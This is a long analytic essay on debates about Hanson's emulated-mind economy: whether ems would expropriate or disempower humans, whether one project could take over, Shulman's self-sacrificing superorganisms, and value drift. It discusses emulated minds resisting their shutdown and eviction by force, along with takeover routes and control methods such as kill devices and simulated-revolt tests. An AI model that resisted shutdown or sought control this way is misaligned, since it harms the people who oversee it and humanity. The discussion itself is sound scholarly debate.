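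Fear of setting a precedent would restrain ems from taking humans' property less than it would restrain short people from killing the tall. Short people would have to choose a cutoff height, and anyone near it would have reason to worry. A law that confiscated the property of biological humans could exempt every em by definition. Slow retired ems might still fear being next, but they would have little power to stop the law if cities adopted Hanson's suggestion of weighting votes by speed, because an em running at human speed would have a thousandth of a typical em's vote.

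Growth gives humans some protection. If people kept consuming as much as they do now while output doubled 12 times, they would use about 0.02% of it, so ems would give up very little by letting them live well. Ems would gain far more by taking humans' capital, because human shareholdings could be a large part of all wealth. It is therefore easier to imagine ems taking the shares and leaving each human a comfortable pension than exterminating humans.

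### A hundred generations in a year

Caplan objects that ems would have many generations in which to expropriate humanity, because thousands of years of em experience would fit into one human year. Even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of doing it, he argues, the chance over the year would be around 40%.

The risk over n generations is 1 − 0.995^n, which is 39% for 100 generations. At the book's typical speed, however, a human year contains only about a thousand em years, or 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk falls to 18%. If a generation is instead a working career, which Hanson puts at about a century, a human year contains ten generations and the risk is 5%.

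Hanson replied that Caplan had read more reassurance into his words than he intended. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he had been clear that he could say little about what happens after the em era's year or two. Caplan answered on Econlib that he wasn't asking for guarantees. His argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out a year into the era as Hanson describes it, and he asked Hanson to say whether that argument was wrong and why.

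Caplan's calculation doesn't show that extinction is probable, since it gives only a 40% chance of losing property, although that would rise to 64% over two years. It also assumes the same risk in every generation, whereas laws that have survived fifty generations may be more secure than new ones. And Caplan doesn't say where the 0.5% risk per generation comes from. With a tenth of that figure, the risk over 100 generations is only 5%.

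But his main point still holds after these corrections. To keep the risk below 10% over 100 generations, ems would have to keep it to about one in a thousand per generation. Human history offers little evidence that any group's property can be that safe for that long, least of all the property of a group that is rich, unarmed and no longer useful. In his reply, Hanson defends a weaker claim and does not address this calculation.

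Caplan's objection applies to Hanson's free ems, not to the docile slaves Caplan expects. To keep humans safe, Hanson wants ems to have a full place in human society, while Caplan expects safety to come from ems who want nothing for themselves.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Humans could also lose their wealth and influence gradually, without any single act of confiscation. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that advances in AI could irreversibly reduce human influence over the economy, politics and culture, with losses in each area reinforcing the others. Institutions serve people today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought to run. When machines take over the work, governments and firms can neglect people with far fewer consequences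 for themselves. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little incentive to give its citizens a say in government. This could happen without any AI disobeying its owner or plotting against anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines the argument claim by claim in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

Ems would end the need for human labour as thoroughly as AI would. Hanson reasons that ems will protect human property because they use the same courts and banks. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think those courts and banks would change. For example, an em city might give shareholders one hour to object when a firm issues new shares to its managers. An em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience that hour as about six weeks, but a human owner might sleep through it. Enough rules like this could move most human wealth to ems without weakening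 the legal protection of em property, so rich ems would have no reason to fear the precedent.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that institutions protect only workers. But today's pensioners vote, many workers are their children, and most workers expect to retire themselves. Ems could expect to become slow but not biological, so human property would be much safer if the law treated slow ems and humans as one class. Hanson gives no strong reason why the law must do so.

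The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could end up with a few capital owners, executives and officials, but finds little argument that these people would lose it too if their AIs stayed loyal. It asks why a few dozen people controlling the leading countries and companies would compete so hard that they disempowered themselves. Mowshowitz thinks they would have no choice, because owners who insist on making decisions themselves lose to owners who let AIs act alone. His answer is stronger for ems because they think so fast that a human owner who takes a weekend to consider an offer keeps em managers waiting for what they experience as more than five years.

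Tyler Cowen, an economist whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that humans were ever in control. He points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite like this, and he sees no reason to expect AIs in China and America to collude. This is a reasonable reply to Caplan, since ems would have to act together to expropriate humanity. But it doesn't answer the argument about institutions, which doesn't depend on collusion.

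Cowen adds that Hanson has worried for years about the lack of control over how cultures evolve. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson recently argued that people should think of AIs as their descendants, and that cultural evolution threatens humanity more than technology does. His position bears on whether it would be bad for AIs to replace humans, but it offers no extra protection to the people alive when it happens.

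### Compared with an AI takeover

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, contrasts them with the conventional story in which AI systems seize control rapidly. With ems, whether a change counts as gradual or rapid depends on whether it is measured in em time or human time. A change spread over two thousand years of em politics would take two years of human time, and biological humans might find it hard to distinguish from a coup.

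Caplan thinks it is silly to call humans marginalised if they own most of the em world. He argues that nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars. Hanson replied that he took the word from audiences who disliked the idea of humans leaving the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could for a while own most of the wealth and direct how ems spent the surplus. But General Motors' shareholders can follow what the managers do and replace them, while human owners who met once a year would leave em managers unsupervised for what the ems would experience as a thousand years.

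For people with capital, Hanson's outcome is still far better than a hostile takeover. They would be alive and enormously rich, in a world run by minds that remember being human. People without capital would depend on insurance or charity. But humans would have no more control than they would under a hostile takeover, and could do little if the ems turned against them.

The wealth might also come too late to be of much use. A portfolio that doubled every month would grow almost 17-million-fold in two years, but its owner would have had only those two years to spend it. Hanson tells audiences to worry less about whether ems would respect human property than about what follows the em era, which he doesn't try to predict.

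## Would many competitors remain, or would one power take over?

Shared courts protect human savings only while no single group is strong enough to overrule them. Hanson expects no group of ems to become that strong, because he thinks most innovation comes in small pieces that many firms find and copy from one another. Suppose ems have to become a thousand times cheaper to run. If a single insight achieves this, whoever has it leads by a factor of a thousand. If it takes 73 improvements of 10% each, a firm that finds one of them leads by 10% until its rivals work out what it did.

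Hanson calls the opposite picture a local intelligence explosion, in a passage of the book reprinted in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In this scenario, a single AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny by world standards. They find a big innovation in the AI's architecture, the overall plan for how its parts fit together, which quickly leads them to several more. Soon the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or at making itself smarter, and it takes over within days to months. Hanson says this "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

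Hanson gives fifteen reasons for doubting it, most of them in a single line. In the reasons about minds, he says that brains resemble cities or economies, where a mass of capable detail matters more than the overall plan, and that humans seem to have pulled ahead of other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. In those about research, he says that a few geniuses don't produce most of its progress, that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than he does, and Muehlhauser agreed.

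Scott Alexander was a little offended that a book so patient with odd ideas mocked this one. In his review, he restated the scenario without the words "genius" and "villain": some group, perhaps Google or a university, builds an AI that can edit its own code, and its intelligence then grows rapidly. He found this no weirder than most of civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two. His reply fairly answers the ridicule but doesn't address the fifteen reasons. The two scenarios are about equally sudden, and differ in whether the whole economy speeds up or only one team does. Bryan Caplan, who disputes much else in the book, agreed with Hanson here. He wrote for Econlib (2013) that superintelligence, if it came at all, would come gradually and in many places, though he was surprised that Hanson took the possibility seriously.

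### The first project's lead

In 2008, Hanson had argued the case for ems in particular in an exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments.

In Hanson's scenario, nobody will pay for a 1% chance of making an em while it costs a trillion dollars. Once the price drops below a billion, dozens of groups try, and most fail within a decade. When one succeeds, investors put much more money into the race. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead. It would spend that time making its ems cheaper. He expected it to cut costs easily by several orders of magnitude, mostly through many small changes, and then to struggle to cut them further. Customers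 and regulators might also need months or years to accept the product. The winner could make trillions of dollars, and its country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but he saw no way for it to take over.

A year is a short lead in most industries, but a country whose output doubled every month would end the year producing thousands of times as much as a stagnant rival, a lead Britain never had. Hanson could answer that growth would take time to reach such speeds. He also listed trade in inputs as one of the things that keep competitors close together, since the winner's suppliers grow with it. Both answers are reasonable, but they make the outcome depend on a slow start and continued trade, not on how short the lead is.

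Shulman thought the winner would have good reason not to sell straight away. Once an em engineer costs less than a human one, the project can staff its own research with copies. He let s stand for the knowledge behind the design, measured in researcher-years, h for the amount of hardware, and e for the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

ds/dt = h · e(s)

where e rises with s, because what the researchers learn makes ems cheaper to run.

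Suppose a project has put 10,000 researcher-years into its design and has hardware for 10,000 ems at human speed. The ems match all the earlier work in one year. If each doubling of total research also doubles the design's efficiency, the same hardware can then run 20,000 ems, who do the next 20,000 researcher-years of work in another year, and efficiency keeps doubling annually. If efficiency triples each time instead, the second doubling of research takes eight months and the third a little over five. If efficiency rises by only half each time, those doublings take 16 and 21 months, and progress gradually slows.

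Shulman wrote that ten times as much hardware would turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. In his equation, the extra hardware divides each of these times by ten, but whether progress speeds up or slows down still depends on e. Even in the slowing case, a project with ten times the hardware would complete five rounds in its first year and make its ems more than seven times as efficient, so diminishing returns are not enough to make a one-year lead harmless.

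Hanson called the argument a "basic economic confusion". He argued that a firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the rent other firms would have paid for them, so the ems cost it as much as they would cost anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that the leader gets its researchers at wholesale prices. Hanson answered that if this were such an advantage, ordinary firms would merge into large cooperatives to buy wholesale from each other. In fact, he said, conglomerates usually do better when broken up. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed.

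Once ems are for hire, Hanson and Miller seem to be right. Before that, rivals lack knowledge of a design that works cheaply, and they can't rent em researchers at any price if the only firm that has them refuses. Shulman thought the leader would refuse, because selling the technology would end its monopoly. How long it could hold out depends on how well it keeps its secrets and whether it can get the hardware.

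The first project to make an em might not have enough computing power to take over. Miller guessed that the first em would be wildly expensive and slow, perhaps needing ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. A group with $300 million might rent $3 billion worth of computers at off-peak hours, just long enough to prove that its em worked. It would still have no em workforce, and rivals would have years to catch up as computers got cheaper. A takeover by the first project is much more plausible if scientists complete the cell models last, when computers are already cheap, because the project could then run a large research staff within weeks. This is also the order of events that Hanson expects would surprise people.

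Shulman thought governments were less likely to leave such a project in private hands than to knowingly let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson replied that ems are nothing like nuclear weapons, which are good only for war, and that firms and countries would adopt ems as they adopt any technology that lowers costs. Shulman has the better argument on this point, because a technology that can supply any number of weapons designers and drone pilots has a military use, whatever its makers intend.

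### Would ems accept eviction?

The ems themselves might also refuse to cooperate. Shulman imagined one of Google's server farms running millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all experts in the same programming language. When a better language appears, copies of Bob, who has learned it, do the work for less, and Google is about to stop paying for the Alices' hardware. The Alices know this, and many other ems expect the same to happen to them soon. Shulman asked whether they would comply or use politics and violence to take what they needed to go on living. Yudkowsky thought it historically unrealistic that ems with ordinary human drives would let slower humans trade them as assets for more than a week.

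Hanson answered that people with an ordinary range of personalities have, in poor societies, accepted starvation, mass slavery and the killing of old people who could no longer work. Few of those societies were totalitarian. As a precaution, he suggested, lenders could fit em bodies with devices that track and disable them. They could also bring in new versions slowly, keep apart the copies that will become obsolete together, and train each clan in several trades so that no single change ends it. They could choose ems who have never rebelled, even in simulated revolts, and let other copies of the same person own the hardware and shut it down. Hanson didn't know which would work best, but he was willing to bet that something would.

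Hanson's comparison between a spur and a guest who forgets a party doesn't help here. Someone with nearly the same memories carries on after a spur ends, but nobody remembers what the Alices knew once they have all gone. Hanson also mentions a more promising idea, which is to guarantee the Alices a slow retirement before they agree to a loan. By his rule that cost is proportional to speed, a firm could keep a thousand Alices at a thousandth of their working speed for the price of one working programmer. He thinks societies that avoid such guarantees would have a competitive advantage, but at that price the advantage would be small.

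Shulman argued that ems will take their owners' capital if the owners can't control them, but that if owners can, a leading power could use the same methods to build a singleton. Hanson replied that lenders already repossess cars and employers already check work histories, and that neither comes close to what a totalitarian world regime would need. His reply is convincing for tracking devices and staggered replacement, but less so for the simulated revolts, because an employer who can observe how a mind behaves in a rebellion it believes to be real can use the same test to choose soldiers. When Shulman asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could establish a singleton by such methods, Hanson gave no figure.

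### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, developed the point into a general argument about evolution. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks some people already have views suited to such sacrifice. In a survey of philosophers he cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Other people might value their own survival highly but give it up for a cause, as soldiers do.

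Ems who accept deletion are more productive. A superorganism can use its members as spurs, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold for jobs of less than an hour. It can also test different kinds of training on thousands of copies, because those that do worse will accept deletion.

Deletion also makes ems trustworthy. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved version, so testers can learn how all the copies will behave at the start by putting some through staged temptations and examining their running software. Experience might later change what a copy wants, so the superorganism deletes each copy after a short time and replaces it with a fresh one.

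Superorganisms then spread through competition. Ems who earn only subsistence wages have nothing to spare, so even a modestly more productive group can outbid them for hardware. A superorganism can also recover its training costs without patent law, because none of its members will undercut it by selling copies of themselves. As with limits on copying, a country that bans superorganisms falls behind one that allows them.

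Superorganisms would also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-interested ems would hold back because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would consider the loss no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, since it could replace the dead as it built new hardware.

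Copies of the same saved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with as many officers as there are other residents. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or an appalling and permanent tyranny. Copies could also make treaties enforceable. Two states that distrust each other could form inspection teams with copies from both sides and run them inside a program that both can read. A team would look at everything relevant, but could send only short, public messages. It would then revert to its saved state, so it would carry no military secrets home. If every superorganism joined such a treaty, they could form a singleton without one conquering the rest.

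Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to want a singleton, a single power with no rivals. Shulman thinks unrestrained competition could destroy much of what ems and humans value. Bostrom adds that a singleton could prevent arms races and a race to colonise space that would burn up the resources everybody wants. In Hanson's own model, such a race happens if there is no singleton.

### Which steps hold up?

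In a post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson observes that both evolution and human organisations enforce shared values much better on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a team agrees more than a nation. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that a system can easily copy into all its parts. Values may instead be mixed up with everything else a mind learns, so that ems who adapt to different jobs come to want different things. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of effort and resources.

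Resets also have a drawback, because what the copies learn is lost when they end, as it is with spurs. Even if the group saved every copy, nobody may know how to merge the lessons of a thousand different jobs into one mind. The em who does best at the average task will probably be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also thinks evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, so making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

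Shulman's superorganism can save new versions of its members after they have learned something, but every new version is a slightly different mind that needs new tests. Resets would therefore suit guards and inspectors better than generals, diplomats or scientists, so the members who direct the group would also be the most likely to drift from its aims.

Hanson's reply makes the claim that superorganisms would outcompete everyone else look weak, because ems can get most of the same gains through property, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an em can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Getting ems to accept this bargain takes far less selection than making them devoted to a group. Ems would need courts anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and those courts could easily apply the same law inside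 a clan. Hanson accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs may be copies of one intensely trained em, and that these copies will find it a bit easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for this to spread to larger scales. Loyalty might still work better than contracts where courts don't reach, for example in preventing foreign firms from pirating a trained mind.

The war example works only when two powers are left. Suppose one of ten equal powers destroys another and keeps a tenth of its own strength. Its share of the world falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and each of the eight untouched powers is now ten times stronger than it is. At one doubling a month, it would need more than three months to recover, which an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience as nearly three centuries. That gives the others plenty of time to act. Shulman has the winner rebuild with the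 spoils of war, but a strike that completely destroys the enemy would leave little to seize except land and raw materials. The example is alarming when there are only two powers, because the threat of retaliation no longer deters a side that doesn't mind the losses.

Hanson's criticism is mostly about what evolution and markets would favour, so it does not rule out uniform armies and police. A government that already controls a country can choose loyal soldiers even if they are less agile. Today a dictator has to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd, and a force of tested copies would remove much of that worry. But the copies would also share every weakness. A rival who stole one copy could try lies and threats on it until one worked, then use the same one on the whole army. A careful ruler might mix copies of several people, but then the soldiers would no longer all have the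 same motives.

Nothing in Hanson's post counts against inspection by treaty either, and it doesn't require the two sides to share any values. But both sides would need to trust the sealed computer, and whoever built the hardware might have hidden a way for messages to get out. If enough powers solved this problem, their agreement could count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even with thousands of firms and clans still competing under it. So Shulman could be right that ems would make a singleton easier to form, even if his argument from productivity is mostly wrong. That kind of singleton would be closer to a federation than a takeover.

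### After the em era

Bostrom discusses Hanson's world in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), but doesn't expect it to last. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, lists his assumptions: cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light, and property rights are strong. The notes describe Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely than a singleton. They add that Bostrom gives multipolar outcomes little space, but that this doesn't reflect a consensus against them.

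According to Bostrom, a clan that copies its members as fast as it can will grow until they are poor, while one that adds members more slowly than its capital grows will get richer per head. If nobody takes the careful clans' property, some wealth above subsistence can last, but if governments keep redistributing it to the new copies, everyone ends up poor. One participant in the next session, *Superintelligence 18*, suggested giving each clan a fixed number of votes and a basic income, however many copies it makes, and leaving the clan to support its copies. Another replied that almost any rule is workable once some power can enforce it everywhere, but that such a power would be a singleton.

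Bostrom thinks the em era would be short because em researchers on very fast hardware would look for more efficient ways to run minds and for AI that doesn't copy a brain. When they succeeded, a second transition would begin. A power that gained a large enough advantage during that transition could take control, so a world that stayed multipolar when ems arrived might still become a singleton. The remaining powers could also unite by treaty, as in Shulman's scheme.

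Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, likewise calls emulation "not a stable state", because ems could design any AI that human researchers could, and do it faster. She sees an opportunity in this. If a country led in emulation by four years, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, and ran its ems a thousand times faster than people, the ems would have four thousand years of their own time to work on making the next kind of AI safe. A leader could also use those years to secure its own position, and she warns that a single clan might take over by economic means or by hacking.

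Hanson's growth study makes his estimate that the em era would last a year or two of clock time seem less arbitrary. Its doubling times imply that the hunting economy doubled about nine times in two million years, and the farming economy about ten times before industry. If the em era also lasted about ten doublings, it would take about ten months with the economy doubling monthly. If the economy doubled only once a year, the era would last about a decade, giving human governments far more time to respond.

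Hanson's forecast of many competitors therefore covers only a very short calendar period and leaves open who would be in charge afterwards. Whether the second transition had a single winner would again depend on how large the steps were and how quickly rivals could copy them. A clan one week behind would be 19 years behind in em time, but its spies and engineers would also have those 19 years to catch up, so speed by itself doesn't favour the leader. If the new AI came in many small improvements, as Hanson expects of progress generally, followers would have something to copy at every stage, whereas one large improvement would give them much less to copy.

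Ems might also be better than people at keeping secrets. In 2008 Hanson argued that leaks would keep rivals from falling far behind, and Shulman answered that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. An em laboratory could test its staff for such sympathies before copying them. It could show the design once to copies of outside contractors and then end those copies. Its own researchers might spend a subjective century on the project without meeting anyone from another firm.

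## Would human values survive the competition?

Competition could cause value drift, in which the dominant minds come to want different things from what earlier people wanted, even if no single power ever takes over. Hanson expected this to happen fast among ems, because cheap copying would bring back a kind of natural selection that modern people have partly escaped.

### Selection catches up

If children tend to take on their parents' values, the values that produce the most descendants should eventually become common. In his 1994 essay, Hanson traced the human taste for comfort, friendship and adventure to this process. People in rich countries now have far fewer children than they could support, which he called a temporary aberration. Their way of life has changed within about a dozen generations, too fast for selection to keep up.

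Hanson mentioned the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families had averaged nine children for a century. If everyone else had two children and no Hutterite ever left, the group would grow 4.5-fold each generation relative to the rest. It could go from one person in a million to half the population in a little over nine generations, or about 230 years. Hanson acknowledged that real groups lose members and that ideas spread between unrelated people, but he thought selection could also act on how readily people adopt outside ideas, and so would prevail in the long run.

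Selection among ems would take less than two centuries, because a copy starts with all the values of its original and can work from its first day. If one em in a million were so keen on copying that its clan doubled every month relative to everyone else, that clan would make up half the population in 20 months.

Most of this early selection would be among values that some people already hold. As wages fell, the ems who kept copying themselves, and whom lenders preferred, would be capable people who value life even when it is hard or short. Their values would soon dominate. Further change would come only when ems' values shifted with age or under extreme conditions, or if employers used mind tweaks. Hanson suspected ordinary human variety would be enough without such tweaks. He noted that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart, and thought a member of a million-copy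 family would try even harder to be different.

Selection wouldn't favour copying for its own sake. Ems who made copies just because they liked having them would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Hanson expected the winners to be ems whose choices bring their lineage the highest long-term financial return, which also affects how they see risk and death. Suppose a copy costs $100, and has a 10% chance of earning $2,000 and a 90% chance of going broke and losing its hardware. An em who makes a thousand copies spends $100,000 and can expect about $200,000 back, but about 900 of the copies will lose their hardware. Ems who can't accept this won't make the copies, while the clans of those who can will double their money.

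Hanson thought the wish to have children might be the hardest value to change. Early ems probably couldn't have children, and later ems would find raising a child a poor investment compared with copying a trained adult. So from the start, selection would work against something many people care about more than their jobs.

### A Disneyland without children

Hanson's early ems are still recognisable people. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked where the same competition might lead if it continued. He argued against assuming that evolution will keep producing better forms of life. Its past success is weak evidence that it will, because only planets where evolution went well have anyone to look back on it.

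In one of his scenarios, researchers learn to separate the parts of an emulated mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An em who does its own accounts finds it can rent a better arithmetic module by the hour. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module that examines its goals and runs its affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so the standard spreads. Ems who still do everything themselves lose business to those who don't. Eventually the economy may consist of rented modules and contain no conscious beings.

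Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon can matter as much as one made of neurons. He repeated the idea in *Superintelligence*, calling such a world "a Disneyland with no children" in a passage that Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) quotes.

In his other scenario the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because they aren't profitable. Profitable work might consist of endless, dull efforts to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

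Bostrom doubts that the value of art and play as signals would preserve much of them. People may write poems or throw parties partly to show off their abilities, much as a peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy. But many such displays serve to attract mates, and ems don't need mates to reproduce. Displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at ceremonies by destroying their own wealth. Lenders today trust a bank statement more than a Rolex, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would have even less use for display. Bostrom's point about auditors seems especially strong for ems, because an employer can test a saved copy of an em instead of judging it by its conversation.

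The outsourcing scenario depends on minds being easy to split into modules, and Bostrom admits they may not be. If an arithmetic module works well only with the language module it developed alongside, the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Hanson's early ems can't be divided at all. In 1994 he wrote that once engineers could merge copies or split off parts of minds, the upload era would be over and he could say little about what came next. Bostrom's scenario begins roughly where Hanson's forecast ends, so the two men disagree less than they seem to.

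They also mean different things by losing. Bostrom points out that minds who enjoy life could go extinct, or could survive and get richer while their share of the world shrinks. Suppose one group of ems spends a tenth of each month's investment gains on enjoyment, while everyone else reinvests everything and doubles their wealth monthly. After two years, the first group is almost five million times richer than when it started, but its wealth relative to the others' has fallen by about 70%. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if it continued, because the others would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly about whether good lives continue could be fairly content with it.

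The group could stay content only if it kept its property and its tastes. Bostrom thought that the others might rob it or lobby for laws against it, and that some members would come to prefer work. Even if a million people wanted joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave somebody else to pay for them. He proposed taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds worth having. He thought only a singleton could keep this up, because any single country that tried would fall behind its rivals.

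### An economy that serves no one

Alexander applies the argument to an imagined company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, and its chief executive wants a yacht. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces each of its people with cheaper software. Its shareholders become banks, which lend in order to grow, and its customers become firms that need trucks to carry raw materials. Every step raises profits. If every company does the same, the economy keeps growing, with new mines, factories and perhaps spacecraft, but nobody benefits from the growth.

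Alexander calls this the Ascended Economy and associates it with the philosopher Nick Land, whom he reads as welcoming it. In the passages quoted in *Alexander on Age of Em*, he places Hanson's world early in the same change. Its workers have already lost their bodies and the ordinary way of having children.

In 2014 Alexander had made a stronger claim. He was "pretty sure" that fierce competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, necessarily removes everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. "Necessarily" is too strong. Competition removes these things only when the people who fall behind can no longer pay for them, and the ems in the example above who spend a tenth of their gains on pleasure can keep doing so as long as the law protects their savings. An economy with human shareholders also still has customers. Alexander thinks people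 might live on their investments in enclaves like those of the Amish while the rest of the economy carries on. The economy could serve no one at all only if its human owners first lost their claims on it.

Alexander accepts that his ancestors would be horrified by his values, and he finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to ems who are happy working 18 hours a day. But he says that his values may be provincial and arbitrary but they are his, and he would make any sacrifice for them. He scorns people who approve in advance of whatever people in the future will believe, because he thinks they are picturing values only slightly more progressive than their own.

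### Before disowning the children

Hanson asks readers to learn how ems live before disowning them. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, he compares readers to parents thinking of disowning a child who has refused to fight for the country or gone to work for a cigarette company. The parents should find out how the child lives, and ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their deepest values or just an opinion they picked up. Foragers often despised neighboring farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. We would advise both to look closely before rejecting their descendants, so he thinks we should consider em life from a typical em's point of view, including what it enjoys, what it is proud of, and what it dislikes about us. If readers still want to disown ems after that, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

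In the same discussion, Hanson said that ems would be poor only in the sense of having to work many hours, since their surroundings would look luxurious to us. A participant objected that ems who cared about such luxuries would lose out to ems who thought only about work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings mustn't distract too much, but thought they could still be luxurious. Another comment quoted a saying that people need something to be enthusiastic about more than they need comfort or luxury. That plausibly describes many contented people today, but it doesn't answer Alexander's complaint, since an em can be enthusiastic because selection has left it only one thing to be enthusiastic about.

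In his reply to Alexander, Hanson said that he wasn't offering long-term assurances and that it was reasonable to worry about what we will lose. His defence of em life therefore covers the same short period as his forecast.

### Should the law protect leisure?

James Hughes, a bioethicist, thought Hanson had left out politics. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two argued about it by email in the spring of 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange. Hughes saw Social Darwinism in the passages on selection, which he thought eliminated every upload who might want a union or a minimum wage. Hanson answered that he had only been forecasting, and that the lightly regulated case was a starting point. Hughes accepted this with some scepticism. The forecast leaves out regulation, but that isn't evidence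 that Hanson opposes it.

Hughes's most useful suggestions were rules that would change which traits selection favors. A law could limit work to 50 hours a week, ban drugs or chips that make workers loyal, or require every upload to spend at least 30% of its processing time on its own unpaid interests.

Hanson objected that a legal wage for uploads would be hard to enforce. Suppose an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets the wage at $100. John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally costs $1 million a year, but running 10,000 hidden copies of himself costs $10,000, and none of them will report him. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer able to run an upload efficiently, in every country, because a single "free wage zone" could undercut the rest. Hughes agreed that enforcement would take global governance.

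The argument is strong against a hundredfold rise in wages, but weaker against the leisure rule. If uploads must spend 30% of their time on themselves, an hour of their work costs about 43% more. Many employers today pay taxes about that high without going into hiding. A country that kept the rule would still lose ground to one that didn't, but a treaty to protect some leisure would be far more likely to succeed than one to keep wages high.

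In a comment on the debate, the novelist David Brin considered changing the uploads' environment instead. He compared uploads in Hanson's scenario to plankton in a simple sea, where the best strategy is to make as many copies as possible. On land, where life is more complicated, some animals do better by raising a few offspring carefully. Brin wondered whether the owners of the computers could make the uploads' world so varied and risky that childhood became worth the resources it takes. Owners who did this would have to give up some output, so competition between countries is a problem for Brin's idea, as it is for Hughes's laws.

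Hughes also wanted to redistribute money from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him who the poor were. A million copies earning $1 a year could count as a million very poor people or as one successful clan. A human might have far more money than any copy but need much more to survive. Hughes admitted that this was a serious problem and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and one representing bodies.

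### More lives or better ones

Limiting copies would raise living standards but prevent most ems from existing. Hughes saw no harm in that, because people who don't exist have no rights. Hanson leaned towards counting their interests. He was grateful that others had created him, and thought it good to create someone whose life is worth living.

This position implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population with very good lives. Suppose $8 million a year can support 1,000 ems at $8,000 each or 100 ems at $80,000 each. If each of the poorer lives is a fifth as good as each of the richer ones, the larger group still has twice the total welfare. Hanson told Hughes that he had never found the conclusion repugnant.

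Hanson had a sharper version of this argument online with a critic called Stuart. He suggested that anyone who recoils from em life must think that most animals, and most people in history, would have been better off never existing. Stuart replied that he would rather they had lived better lives than been more numerous. He feared a Malthusian world, where population grows until income per head falls to subsistence. To avoid it, he would gladly accept a future with no mathematicians, no men, no academics and no copy of himself. Asked to compare em life with life now, Hanson said that ems would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and "that sounds good to me".

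Ems would be an addition only if humans kept what they have. If ems took human property, or filled space that people would otherwise have used for better lives, the choice would be between one population and another. The comparison also depends on someone being able to tell which lives are worth living. A 56-year-old translator in the same discussion had a sweet husband and a lovely cat but couldn't say whether the good had outweighed the bad. If someone had proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would have asked why on earth they wanted to.

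Hanson's free ems have an advantage over human babies, because a copy is made only when someone with almost the same mind expects its life to be worth living. But the ems who agree to copying most readily make the most copies. Their judgment is still some evidence that their lives are worth living, but it is weaker than it would be without this selection.

### Fear of descendants

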